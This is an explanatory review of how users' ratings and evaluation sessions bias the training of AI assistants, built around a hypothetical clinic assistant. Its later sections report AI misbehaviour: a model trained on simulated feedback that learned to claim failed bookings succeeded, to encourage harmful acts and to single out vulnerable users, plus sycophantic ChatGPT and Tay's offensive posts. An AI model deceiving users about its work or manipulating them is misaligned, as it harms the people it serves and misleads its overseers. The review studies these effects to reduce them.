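A listener's response to each song may influence which songs the algorithm chooses next, so she may accept less enjoyment now in return for better songs later.

The model also helps to explain why ratings are easy to use strategically. If a listener skips a song she likes, she misses the rest of it, but pressing "like" or "dislike" doesn't change how the song sounds. Her immediate satisfaction may be the same whichever button she presses, so even a small expected benefit later can decide her choice. The same is true of thumbs-up and thumbs-down on an assistant's answer. Edits are harder to use strategically because the nurse needs a correct text to send to the patient, and a strategic edit would leave her with one she didn't want to send.

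Cen and colleagues used a music player they had built to test the idea on 750 people. Half expected to receive personal recommendations at the end. The others knew that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences, and did not expect recommendations. In a warm-up session, everyone listened as they would on their usual music service. Before a second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The researchers controlled which songs the player recommended, so differences in recommendations could not explain differences in how people reacted.

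People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time. This comparison alone doesn't prove that they were steering the algorithm, since mentioning the buttons also reminds people to use them. The comparison between people who did and did not expect recommendations is more convincing, because both groups knew that researchers were studying their behaviour, yet they behaved differently on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues argue from such patterns that a wish to do what the experimenters wanted can't be the main explanation.

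In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they steered recommendations on the services they used in everyday life. Some ignored content they liked, browsed in a private window or kept separate accounts for different moods. Others said they didn't want to manipulate their algorithm.

People who use private windows withhold data rather than change it. Patients might do the same if they saw a notice that their conversations could train the assistant. They might opt out, leave out personal details or avoid asking an embarrassing question. Neither Cen and colleagues, who studied music listeners, nor the researchers who used bargaining games measured how such a notice affects what people tell an assistant. If the notice mainly discouraged people with sensitive conditions, the remaining conversations would have selection bias even if every rating were sincere.

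The delay before feedback takes effect is another reason to be careful when applying these results to assistants. A listener can expect her "likes" to improve her own recommendations, perhaps within minutes. When a patient rates an assistant's answer about her blood test, her rating may contribute to a model released months later, when she no longer needs the answer. She has less reason to steer the model for her own benefit, though she might still steer it to help other patients.

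### A score or a lesson

Developers usually treat a rating as a measure of how good a response was, but a user who knows that ratings train the assistant may choose one to teach it something. That rating can differ from the user's actual opinion of the response, even when the user is honest and wants the assistant to improve.

Suppose the patient corrects the advice about breakfast, and the assistant replies that she may have only water after midnight, but the cutoff in her letter is 11 pm. If she is scoring the answer, she should press thumbs-down, because the time is still wrong. But if she is thinking like a teacher, she may press thumbs-up to reward the assistant for getting closer. The developer would then have a label that marks midnight as correct.

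A patient could also exaggerate. If she finds an answer slightly too long, she might call it "unhelpful" because she assumes a mild complaint will get lost among thousands of others. A training program can't ask her what she meant, so if everyone with a mild complaint did this, the developer would conclude that length was a serious problem.

These cases are hypothetical. The ultimatum game experiments show that people will change a costly choice when they know it trains an AI, and the music experiment shows that people adjust how they use rating buttons to suit how they think the algorithm works. None of these experiments used a language-model assistant, so developers can't use them to estimate how many thumbs-up ratings are meant to teach the model.

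### Users who teach harmful behaviour

Some people who know they are training a model teach it to behave badly. In 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations with people on Twitter. According to Treiman and colleagues (2023), users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut down the account within 16 hours because of its offensive posts.

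Like the participants in the ultimatum game, Tay's users knew they were influencing a machine, but they taught it something very different. The setting may explain much of the difference. Participants in the ultimatum game have only two choices, one of which is an obvious way to object to unfairness. On Twitter, people could write whatever they liked, and an outrageous reply from Tay publicly rewarded anyone who had tried to provoke it. The laboratory results therefore don't show that people generally behave better when they train an AI.

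People who try to provoke a chatbot may still rate it sincerely, as happened with BlenderBot 3, so a developer who discarded all their feedback would throw out useful complaints along with the sabotage.

Users who teach a model something that suits them may be harder to notice. Treiman and colleagues warn that doctors might train an AI to confirm their own diagnoses, which could make them less open to evidence for a different one. At the clinic, a nurse who is tired of answering the phone might consistently prefer replies that discourage patients from calling. Each of her choices could look reasonable, and she would not be sabotaging the assistant, but together the choices might teach it to keep patients away when they need help.

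### Which preference should the model learn?

Treiman and colleagues see the change in behaviour as a problem for any system that tries to learn people's real preferences. If people reject a $3 offer only when they are training an AI, a model trained on their choices will wrongly predict that they reject such offers in general.

Treiman told the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, in an article that GovTech republished, that people who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive with special care, and the car would learn to stop at every yellow light. She thinks a perfectly careful car could be more dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often go through short yellow lights. She suggested that the car might have to go through yellow lights too, if the drivers around it usually do.

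But a self-driving car needs different data for predicting other drivers than for deciding how to drive. To predict what the driver behind it will do, it needs to learn from people's ordinary driving. For at least some of its own decisions, careful driving may be a better model. An assistant mostly faces the second kind of problem. The clinic needs it to tell patients not to eat breakfast before a fasting test, rather than predict whether they will.

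Developers therefore have good reason to treat some of these changes as considered judgments. A patient should think about other people when she is training an assistant for them, though she has no reason to when she is only choosing an answer for herself. She may enjoy hearing that her question was excellent and still press thumbs-down because she doesn't want medical advice from a flatterer. If the developer treated her rating as biased and changed it to match her enjoyment, the assistant would learn to flatter. Similarly, when the listener skips a song she likes, her skip is better evidence of what she wants from the service than her enjoyment of the song is.

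What people say on reflection can be at least as good a guide to what they want as their ordinary behaviour. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses how an AI that acts for someone could learn how much risk that person wants to take. A developer could observe the person's choices or ask them directly. The paper cites research in which people's answers to a direct question about their willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude to risk. Other self-reported information, such as whether they smoked and how many traffic offences they had, also predicted their behaviour in experiments with real money.

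The experiments give little evidence that people thought carefully about their judgments. People rejected unfair offers at about the same rate regardless of who would later encounter the AI, and they continued to do so after the training had stopped. If Treiman and colleagues are right that people relied on intuition, a developer has less reason to prefer the choices people make as trainers to the ones they make for themselves. But the evidence for intuition is indirect, and people might still judge unfair offers to be wrong after careful thought.

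People can disagree about what is fair even after careful thought. Almost everyone would recognise a $1 share of $10 as unfair, but Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about how to allocate donated kidneys, where waiting time, age and urgency may each favour a different patient. When people train a model according to their own idea of fairness, the result depends on who took part. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that developers should give machines explicit ethical rules and not just combine the choices of many people, most of whom are not ideal moral examples. Explicit rules make the decision visible, although somebody still has to choose them.

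For the fasting time, it shouldn't matter which preference the clinic uses, because the time in the letter is 11 pm whether the patient is thinking of herself or of everyone else. It does matter for length, tone and warnings, because a patient may sincerely want one answer for herself and another for other patients. The clinic could ask her both "Did this answer suit you?" and "Should other patients get an answer like this?" If she answers yes to the first and no to the second, the developer can use the first reply to adapt the assistant to her and the second to decide what it should learn for everyone.

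## How a bias in the labels passes into the model

A training program receives the same thumbs-up whether the patient was helped, was being polite or wanted to teach the assistant something. The harm from misleading labels depends on which answers receive them, so a data set with many misleading labels can be safer to train on than one with a few. The worked examples below use invented numbers, except where they name a study.

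### Accidental clicks

Suppose patients compare an answer that gives the correct fasting time with one that allows breakfast, and 80% of them prefer the correct one. One click in ten lands on the wrong answer by accident. The correct answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the recorded comparisons. If p is the honest share and ε is the accident rate, the recorded share is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

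The correct answer keeps its majority as long as ε, the share of accidental clicks, is below one half. If three in ten clicks are accidental, the labels still favor the correct answer 62% of the time. At five in ten, the labels carry no information, and above that, most of them favor the wrong answer.

Accidents shrink the majority without reversing it, and they shrink the difference in reward too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Without accidents, the gap here is 1.39. It falls to 1.05 when the accident rate is 10% and to 0.49 when the rate is 30%. At the 30% rate, collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.49 more precise but doesn't move it back toward 1.39. The clinic would also need about nine times as many comparisons as it would without accidents to be equally sure which answer patients preferred.

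Fine-tuning penalizes the assistant for moving away from its starting point, and a smaller gap does less to offset that penalty. The assistant therefore moves in the right direction but improves less than it should.

### Kindness towards every answer

Unlike an accidental error, politeness nearly always raises a rating. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores. If two answers deserve scores of 2 and 1, and every user adds 0.7 to both out of politeness, the difference is still 1. The better answer still wins 73% of comparisons, so the added politeness doesn't bias a reward model trained on them.

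This works only if patients are equally lenient with both answers. They may well be more lenient with the worse one, because it has more to forgive. If they add 0.7 to the good answer's score and 1.2 to the bad one's, the gap falls from 1 to 0.5 and the good answer wins only 62% of the time.

Raters' kindness also doesn't cancel out when a developer builds pairs from separate ratings. Suppose a moderator's presence raises ratings by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. One answer gets 5.5 on a private form, and another gets 5.9 from a patient sitting next to the moderator. The developer marks the second answer as better, although it would have got about 5.2 in private.

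When patients label single answers as good or bad, their courtesy doesn't cancel out as it can when they compare two answers. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. Patients approve all the good ones and, out of courtesy, 30% of the bad ones. The developer now has 72 answers labeled good, 12 of which are bad. If the developer trains the assistant to reproduce the approved answers, one in six of the training examples is a bad answer. That share would be the same with 10,000 answers.

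A reward model trained to predict the labels can still rank the answers correctly if it can tell the two kinds apart, because it learns that good ones get approval every time and bad ones 30% of the time. KTO, with equal weights on approvals and objections, makes a bad answer more likely each time somebody approves of it and less likely each time somebody objects. At 30% approval, objections are in the majority, so training makes bad answers less common. But if six patients in ten approve of the wrong fasting instruction out of courtesy, approvals outnumber objections and training makes the instruction more common.

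### Favour for one kind of answer

A bias does the most damage when it depends on something in the text. Write q(y) for the quality of an answer, f(y) for a feature of it (1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if not), and b for the extra credit that people give to the feature. The chance that they choose y⁺ over y⁻ is then

σ(q(y⁺) − q(y⁻) + b[f(y⁺) − f(y⁻)])

A reward model trained on these choices learns q + b·f as its score. More labels bring the score closer to that sum, but they can't be used to tell how much of it is quality (q) and how much is the bonus (b·f).

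Suppose a patient writes, "A light breakfast is fine before my blood test, isn't it?" One answer agrees with her and the other corrects her. If the answers were judged only on accuracy, the correction would score 0.5 higher and win 62% of comparisons. If agreement also earns a bonus of 0.9, the agreeing answer scores 0.4 higher and wins 60%, and collecting more comparisons at the clinic doesn't change that.

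Each of the biases described in the earlier sections can lead patients to reward or penalise a particular feature of an answer. A patient who wants to please the developer favours the style of the developer's new version. One who wants to seem responsible favours a long answer with three warnings, and one who hopes to teach the assistant to be brief marks down every long answer, even correct ones.

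### The choices in Bangalore as rewards

Dell and colleagues' interviews comparing two phones suggest how large such a bonus can be. When both phones played the same video, 103 men preferred the one with the interviewer's "new player" and 41 preferred the other. The logarithm of those odds, ln(103/41), is about 0.92, and all of it is bias because the videos were identical. Allowing for chance, the range is roughly 0.6 to 1.3. Splitting the 56 men who saw no difference equally between the phones lowers the estimate to 0.64.

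The degraded video produced a much larger shift among the rickshaw drivers. When nobody claimed either player, four drivers chose the bad picture and 38 chose the good one, a log-odds of −2.25. When the foreign interviewer claimed the player with the bad picture, 27 chose it and 19 chose the other, a log-odds of +0.35. Her claim, together with everything else that differed between those interviews, moved the log-odds by about 2.6. A bonus of that size would cancel the lead of an answer that 93% of people honestly preferred. With so few drivers, the true shift could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.8, and a foreigner with a translator is an extreme case.

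A model trained on the Bangalore choices between identical videos would not pick up the bias. A reward model receives the request and the answers, not the moderator's introduction, and nothing in the picture showed whose player it was. The bias can pass into the model only if the favoured label correlates with something in the text. That could easily happen at the clinic, because the new version of an assistant usually writes differently from the old one. If the new version uses bullet points and a cheerful opening, and patients favour it because it is new, the reward model can learn to score answers with those features 0.92 higher.

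The bias becomes close to random noise if the team introduces each style as the new version half the time. Suppose the better style has a true lead of 0.5, and the word "new" adds or subtracts 0.92. The better style then wins about 60% of comparisons, instead of the 62% it would win without the bias.

### How training enlarges a small lead

A reward model that slightly favours agreement can produce an assistant that agrees nearly all the time. The best possible model under the reward and the penalty multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that, before training, the assistant agrees with the patient about breakfast 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. With the lead of 0.4 from the example above, training would have these effects:

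| Penalty strength β | The odds of agreeing grow by a factor of | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 96% |

In the last row, a 60–40 split among patients becomes a 96–4 split in the assistant's answers. Real training usually doesn't reach this ideal, but it shifts the answers in the same direction.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree with users more often. It does so if, among the answers the original model would give, the agreeing ones tend to earn more reward. The effect is small when the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has little variation to act on.

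They then traced the reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in average reward between the two kinds. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, labels are unlimited and the training pressure is weak, the gap depends on the log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, averaged over those comparisons. The kind of answer that wins most of the votes can therefore earn the lower average reward. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons against nine out of ten correcting answers, but only 1% against the tenth, which quotes the clinic's letter. Agreement wins 54% of the votes, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative, so corrections earn the higher average reward. A few comparisons in which patients overwhelmingly choose the correction can outweigh many in which they lean slightly towards agreement.

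### What people reward

Raters seem to give extra credit for a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. The crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive answers. When the researchers carefully checked the answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though that could also be because good answers sound more assertive.

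These raters had no obvious reason to flatter anybody, but they trusted a confident tone, as the patient might if the assistant told her firmly that breakfast was fine. It is less certain whether training on such ratings makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

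More recent experiments tested how people respond to an AI that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine that they had written an online forum post about a dispute in which the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI response that either defended the writer or agreed with the forum. Another 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. In both experiments, people who received sycophantic responses rated the quality of the responses 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

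The live conversations probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The researchers had instructed the version of GPT-4o that didn't flatter to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and people may have rated it lower for being harsh or, in some conflicts, wrong. The forum experiment partly avoids this problem because its critical responses followed a human verdict, but its participants were judging someone else's conflict.

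Asking for reasons might not have exposed the bias, because participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic AI as for the critical one.

Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a program to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The program looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. In some of these, the assistant confirmed that a user was the victim of a conspiracy or wrote all of a user's romantic messages. Such conversations received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average.

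The timing of the rating seems to matter. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief also received more approval than average. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its judgments received well below average approval, and many of them contained signs of regret. A patient who rates the breakfast advice in the evening, before her wasted trip to the clinic, is like the users who held a false belief and were still satisfied with the conversation.

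We can't tell from this comparison whether users gave a thumbs-up because of the troubling passages. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate may also differ from those who don't. But the pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just the result of a few topics that people rate generously.

### Whether reward models learn the preference

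Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They scored the corrections higher on the rest, so they did not consistently favour agreement.

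The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. This is good evidence that a bias in the reward predicts how behaviour will change. It is weaker evidence about the raters, because a reward model may also give a correction a low score when it fails to identify the right answer.

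A similar test by Sharma and colleagues had a milder result. They used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and 360 invented conversations designed to elicit the behaviour they were studying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. Selecting answers by their reward barely changed the share of troubling ones. The reward model did not strongly favour such answers despite users' apparent liking for them, possibly because its training covered more than approval, but it did little to discourage them either. The program that classified the answers was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect.

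### A model trained on simulated users

An older experiment studied how feedback affects a trained assistant, but used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on those ratings with KTO, collected new ratings of the trained model and repeated the process.

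In one task, which resembled the work of the clinic's assistant, a user asked for a booking, the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users reacted badly to news of an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model gave almost entirely safe advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage them.

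The therapy task also shows how an average can hide a bias. The researchers changed the simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the formula above, the bonus b depended on the user as well as the answer. At the clinic, false reassurance might get poor feedback from patients in general and very good feedback from the few who write that they can't face bad news. A reward based on the whole conversation can differ between the two groups.

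Filtering the training data helped only in part. When another model removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but began to talk users out of booking at all. Models that had learned harmful behaviour often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers, so their experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do so. It does show that ordinary training on thumbs ratings can teach a model to find and exploit users who reward bad answers, even when there are very few of them. The models were small and are now old, but the researchers saw the same pattern in a model with 27 billion parameters.

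### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, is the best-documented public case of users' ratings contributing to a fault in a released assistant. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

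OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the added signal from thumbs ratings and better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

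An extra reward signal can make training encourage behavior that the main signal penalizes. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.5 from an answer's score for flattering the user, while the ratings add 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.22. If they make up 40% and both signals stay the same, flattery raises the total by 0.06, and training starts to encourage it. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

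The tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results looked good. But if a model has learned to earn approval through flattery, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement. The clinic would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant on thumbs-up given out of courtesy and then judged the assistant by its share of thumbs-up.

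OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. Its initial statement promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. That would address ratings that people later regret, but a user who never discovers an error in an answer may stay satisfied with it for years.

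### Which bias was responsible

The update can't show how much harm the ratings did, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a model that lacked only the ratings. Even a precise measure of the ratings' effect would not reveal why users gave them. A user might give an agreeable answer the same approving click whether she enjoys it, believes it, is being polite to the machine, or wants the model to be kinder to other people.

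The experiments also do not isolate any of these motives in a trained model. Dell and colleagues measured the effect of an interviewer's claim but did not train a model on the answers. Cheng and colleagues measured a preference for agreement, and Williams and colleagues trained models on a bias they had written themselves. To test whether such a motive passes into a model, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some on labels from people who faced a particular cue and others on labels from people who did not, and then compare the models' answers.

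*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that strain also changes what annotators reward, whether or not an answer agrees with anybody. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, which would make the bias strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but nearly all users who rate an assistant's answers wrote the requests themselves. If they are right, a patient who wrongly believes she may eat breakfast would reward an answer that agrees with her because she thinks it is correct, even on a private form and with no thought of pleasing a developer or affecting training.

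## How to measure and reduce the bias

A patient who sincerely believes she may eat breakfast will approve of the wrong answer however the session is designed, and only a check against the clinic's instructions will catch the error. But much of the bias in sessions depends on who asks for feedback, how they ask and what they have told the patient beforehand, all of which the clinic controls.

### Changing the session

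The easiest change is to hide which version of the assistant is the developer's. This targets demand characteristics, and it has better evidence than the other changes. In Bangalore, far fewer rickshaw drivers chose the degraded video when nobody claimed to have made it. The moderator shouldn't know which version is which either, so a colleague has to set up the session and keep the key. Hiding the source may still fail, since patients who have used the assistant for a year will recognise the old version's style, and members of a co-design group will recognise rules they wrote themselves. It also doesn't correct for patients who are polite about both versions.

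If patients have to know that one version is new, or will guess, the clinic can randomize which answer is labeled "new" and which one patients read first. Ma and colleagues swapped labels like this in their study of "new" and "old" products. The bias then acts as noise, so the clinic needs more comparisons to detect a difference between the versions. The clinic would also be telling some patients something false about where an answer came from, which it would have to justify beforehand and explain to them afterwards.

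Participants should feel less need to help a moderator who has no stake in the product, or to spare his feelings. The evidence is indirect and mixed. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) mentions two experiments. In one, in Sierra Leone, a white foreigner's presence distorted how much people gave away in a game. In the other, an actor tried and failed to influence players through the delivery of the instructions. Dell and colleagues cite a study of 16 Indian graduate students in the United States, who gave more feedback on a website to an Indian interviewer than to an American one. On ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, they advise keeping the differences between interviewer and participant small. At the clinic, a nurse may be a poor choice because patients depend on nurses for their care. But an outsider costs money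 and may not know enough about fasting tests to ask a good follow-up question.

Asking about events instead of opinions also targets both biases. Dell and colleagues recommend this, along with checking the replies against other data. They are experienced researchers, but they don't report a trial that compared the two kinds of question. The drawback is that answers about events won't show the team whether the assistant sounded cold.

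Private written answers mainly counter politeness and the wish to look competent. The side-by-side studies in Quirk's support using them, since people were franker when fewer others were around. But people write little, as the empty comment fields in Mertsiotaki and colleagues' study showed, and a form gives no chance to ask what a patient meant. Forms also suit patients who read and write easily. According to Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias*, promising confidentiality makes some people more trusting and others more suspicious. A sensible compromise is to have the patient write down her rating and the main problem before anyone discusses the answer with her, so that the conversation can explain the rating without changing it.

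### Showing people somebody else's criticism

These measures all try to take pressure off the participant. In *You Can Always Do Better!*, Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues (2018) instead showed participants critical comments from other people. They were studying social proof, the tendency to treat what others do as a guide to how to behave.

This might work because people who think it is rude to find fault learn that others have already done so and that nobody minded. The method also takes little effort, since the team only has to leave a few comments where participants will see them.

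However, other people's opinions can change a rating without making it more accurate. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* summarises a randomised experiment on a website where users rated things. Artificially raising ratings made later positive ratings 32% more likely and increased final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct ratings that the researchers had lowered, so criticism might lead some patients to defend the assistant. Both manipulations also led more users to rate, which changes who gives feedback as well as what they say.

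The clinic could still try showing patients critical comments to find faults, but it shouldn't train on the ratings collected that way. The comments should preferably be about something other than the breakfast advice, such as slow replies. If a patient then objects to the advice, she won't have got the objection from the comments.

### Rating one's own measures

A team that can't remove a bias can still tell readers which of its results the bias could have produced. Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this in *Asking Questions the Right Way*. They built PAWNI, a system that asks a user questions about a complex task and uses the answers to write a long, detailed prompt. Four people each did one task with an ordinary chatbot, then did the same task with PAWNI after a day's break.

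The researchers took several of the precautions described above. The person who ran each session had no authority over the participant. Participants marked the chatbot's output against a printed checklist before discussing it, and filled in the questionnaires alone. Two raters scored how complete the prompts were without knowing which condition each prompt came from. The researchers then rated how easily participants' wish to please them or to look good could have affected each measure.

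| Measure | Exposure, in Sankar and colleagues' judgment |
|---|---|
| Usability score; direct preference between the two systems | High |
| Output quality, marked against the printed checklist | Moderate |
| Reported workload | Moderate |
| Number of messages; time taken; completeness of the prompt | Low |
| Brain activity, from electrodes on the scalp | Very low |

PAWNI scored 98.1 out of 100 for usability, and the commercial chatbots scored 79.4. Sankar and colleagues report the comparison but say it can't be interpreted on its own, because a research prototype is unlikely to be so much easier to use than mature products. They base their conclusions on the measures they consider less exposed to bias.

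Some of those measures look more exposed to bias than the table suggests. Every participant needed only one message to the chatbot with PAWNI's prompt, compared with an average of 6.25 without it, but the participants decided for themselves when the output was satisfactory. Someone who wanted the prototype to succeed could have stopped sooner. The raters may have guessed which prompts were PAWNI's, since these averaged 2,251 words and the participants' own averaged 538. Objective measures can also be biased, as the keyboard study by Iarygina and colleagues showed.

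The fixed order is a separate problem. Participants always used PAWNI in the later session, and people presumably do better on a task they have already spent a session on. Familiarity with the task therefore seems to favor PAWNI, though Sankar and colleagues argue that it works against PAWNI and makes their result conservative.

With only four participants, the study could not have settled much, as the researchers acknowledge, but their table is still worth copying. If the clinic added an exposure column to its coded records, an engineer could quickly see that one patient had chosen the new version in front of its developer and that another had read her correction from a letter.

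### The same answer under two labels

To measure how large the bias is in its own sessions, rather than only judge it "high" or "low", the clinic can show patients the same answer twice, labeled once as the "new version" and once as the "current version". Because the answers are identical, any overall preference for one label is bias.

Suppose that, of 60 patients, 36 prefer the answer from the "new" version, 18 prefer the other and six see no difference. The logarithm of the odds is ln(36/18), or 0.69. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the word "new" then has about the same effect as an improvement that would win two thirds of comparisons. With so few patients, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3. Narrowing the range to 0.2 either way takes roughly 400 choices, so the clinic's usual dozen participants are too few to measure the bias, even though it can still affect them.

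This is harder with text than with video, because anyone can see that two paragraphs on one screen are identical. The men in Bangalore had to compare the second clip with their memory of the first. The clinic can put the copies far apart in the session, with other answers between them, and ask for a rating each time. Or it can show the answer under one label to half of the patients and under the other label to the rest, then compare the average ratings. The second method needs more people, because some patients rate everything higher than others do.

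The clinic can also label the copies without deceiving the patient. The old and new versions will sometimes give identical answers to a short question. If the clinic uses only those answers, both labels are true.

### A bias term in the Bradley–Terry model

Most comparisons that a developer wants to train on are between different answers, where quality and label both affect the choice. The Bradley–Terry model can allow for this with one more term:

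P(A beats B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + b·c)

Here q is the quality of an answer, and b is the extra credit people give an answer for being labeled "new". The value of c is 1 if the label was on answer A, −1 if it was on B, and 0 if neither answer had it.

Suppose answer A comes from the new version and always says so. Patients prefer it in 150 of 200 comparisons, which is a log-odds of ln(150/50), or 1.10. The model then has a single equation for two unknowns:

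q(A) − q(B) + b = 1.10

Answer A might be much better and the label might have no effect, or the answers might be equally good and the label might account for the entire 1.10. Another 10,000 comparisons of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate the two effects.

Now suppose the clinic tosses a coin before each comparison to decide which answer gets the label. When A has it, patients choose A in 150 of 200 comparisons, as before. When B has it, they choose A in 90 of 200, a log-odds of ln(90/110), or −0.20. That gives a second equation:

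q(A) − q(B) − b = −0.20

The difference in quality is half the sum of the two results, 0.45, and the bias is half their difference, 0.65. Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.2 either way. So answer A is better, and would win about 61% of comparisons without labels, rather than the 75% the developer would have reported.

A coin flip decides which answer gets the label because the calculation assumes that the two sets of patients are alike. If a moderator chose instead, he might label the short answer whenever a patient seemed impatient. Impatient patients would have picked the short answer anyway, but the model would attribute that preference to the label.

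The model also assumes that the label helps every answer equally. That may be wrong if people expect more from something new and mark it down more for an obvious mistake. A third group of patients who see no labels gives a direct estimate of the difference in quality, which can be used to check this assumption. Dell and colleagues needed such a group in their second experiment because the interviewer always claimed the player with the degraded video. They could separate the effect of her claim from the effect of picture quality only because they also ran interviews in which she claimed neither player.

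A developer can build the term into a reward model. During training, the model takes in the position of the label along with the request and the two answers, and learns b together with the scores. The developer then sets c to zero and uses only the scores. The same method can include a separate term for each moderator. It works only if somebody recorded the labels and the moderators, and it removes only the bias those records capture. If patients choose long answers to seem responsible, the model will still score length as quality. The correction remains a proposal, because neither Dell and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues trained a reward model on their participants' choices.

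### Creating demand on purpose

Besides labels, a patient may pick up other cues that nobody thought to record. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth have a method that works without knowing what those cues were. They openly push some participants in one direction and others in the opposite direction, and assume that the answer people would give without a push lies somewhere between the two groups' answers.

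In seven online experiments, about 19,000 people did one of 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing, or working for points. In the weak version of the method, the instructions told some participants that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others the same thing with "less". Neither statement was a lie, because the researchers did expect each to have the effect it described. The strong version began with the words "You will do us a favor if".

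The gap between people pushed toward higher responses and people pushed toward lower ones averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak wording, and in most tasks it could have been due to chance. With the strong wording, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations and reached 1.06 in one task. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably small, but that people can respond strongly to a clear signal. The first conclusion agrees with Mummolo and Peterson's results.

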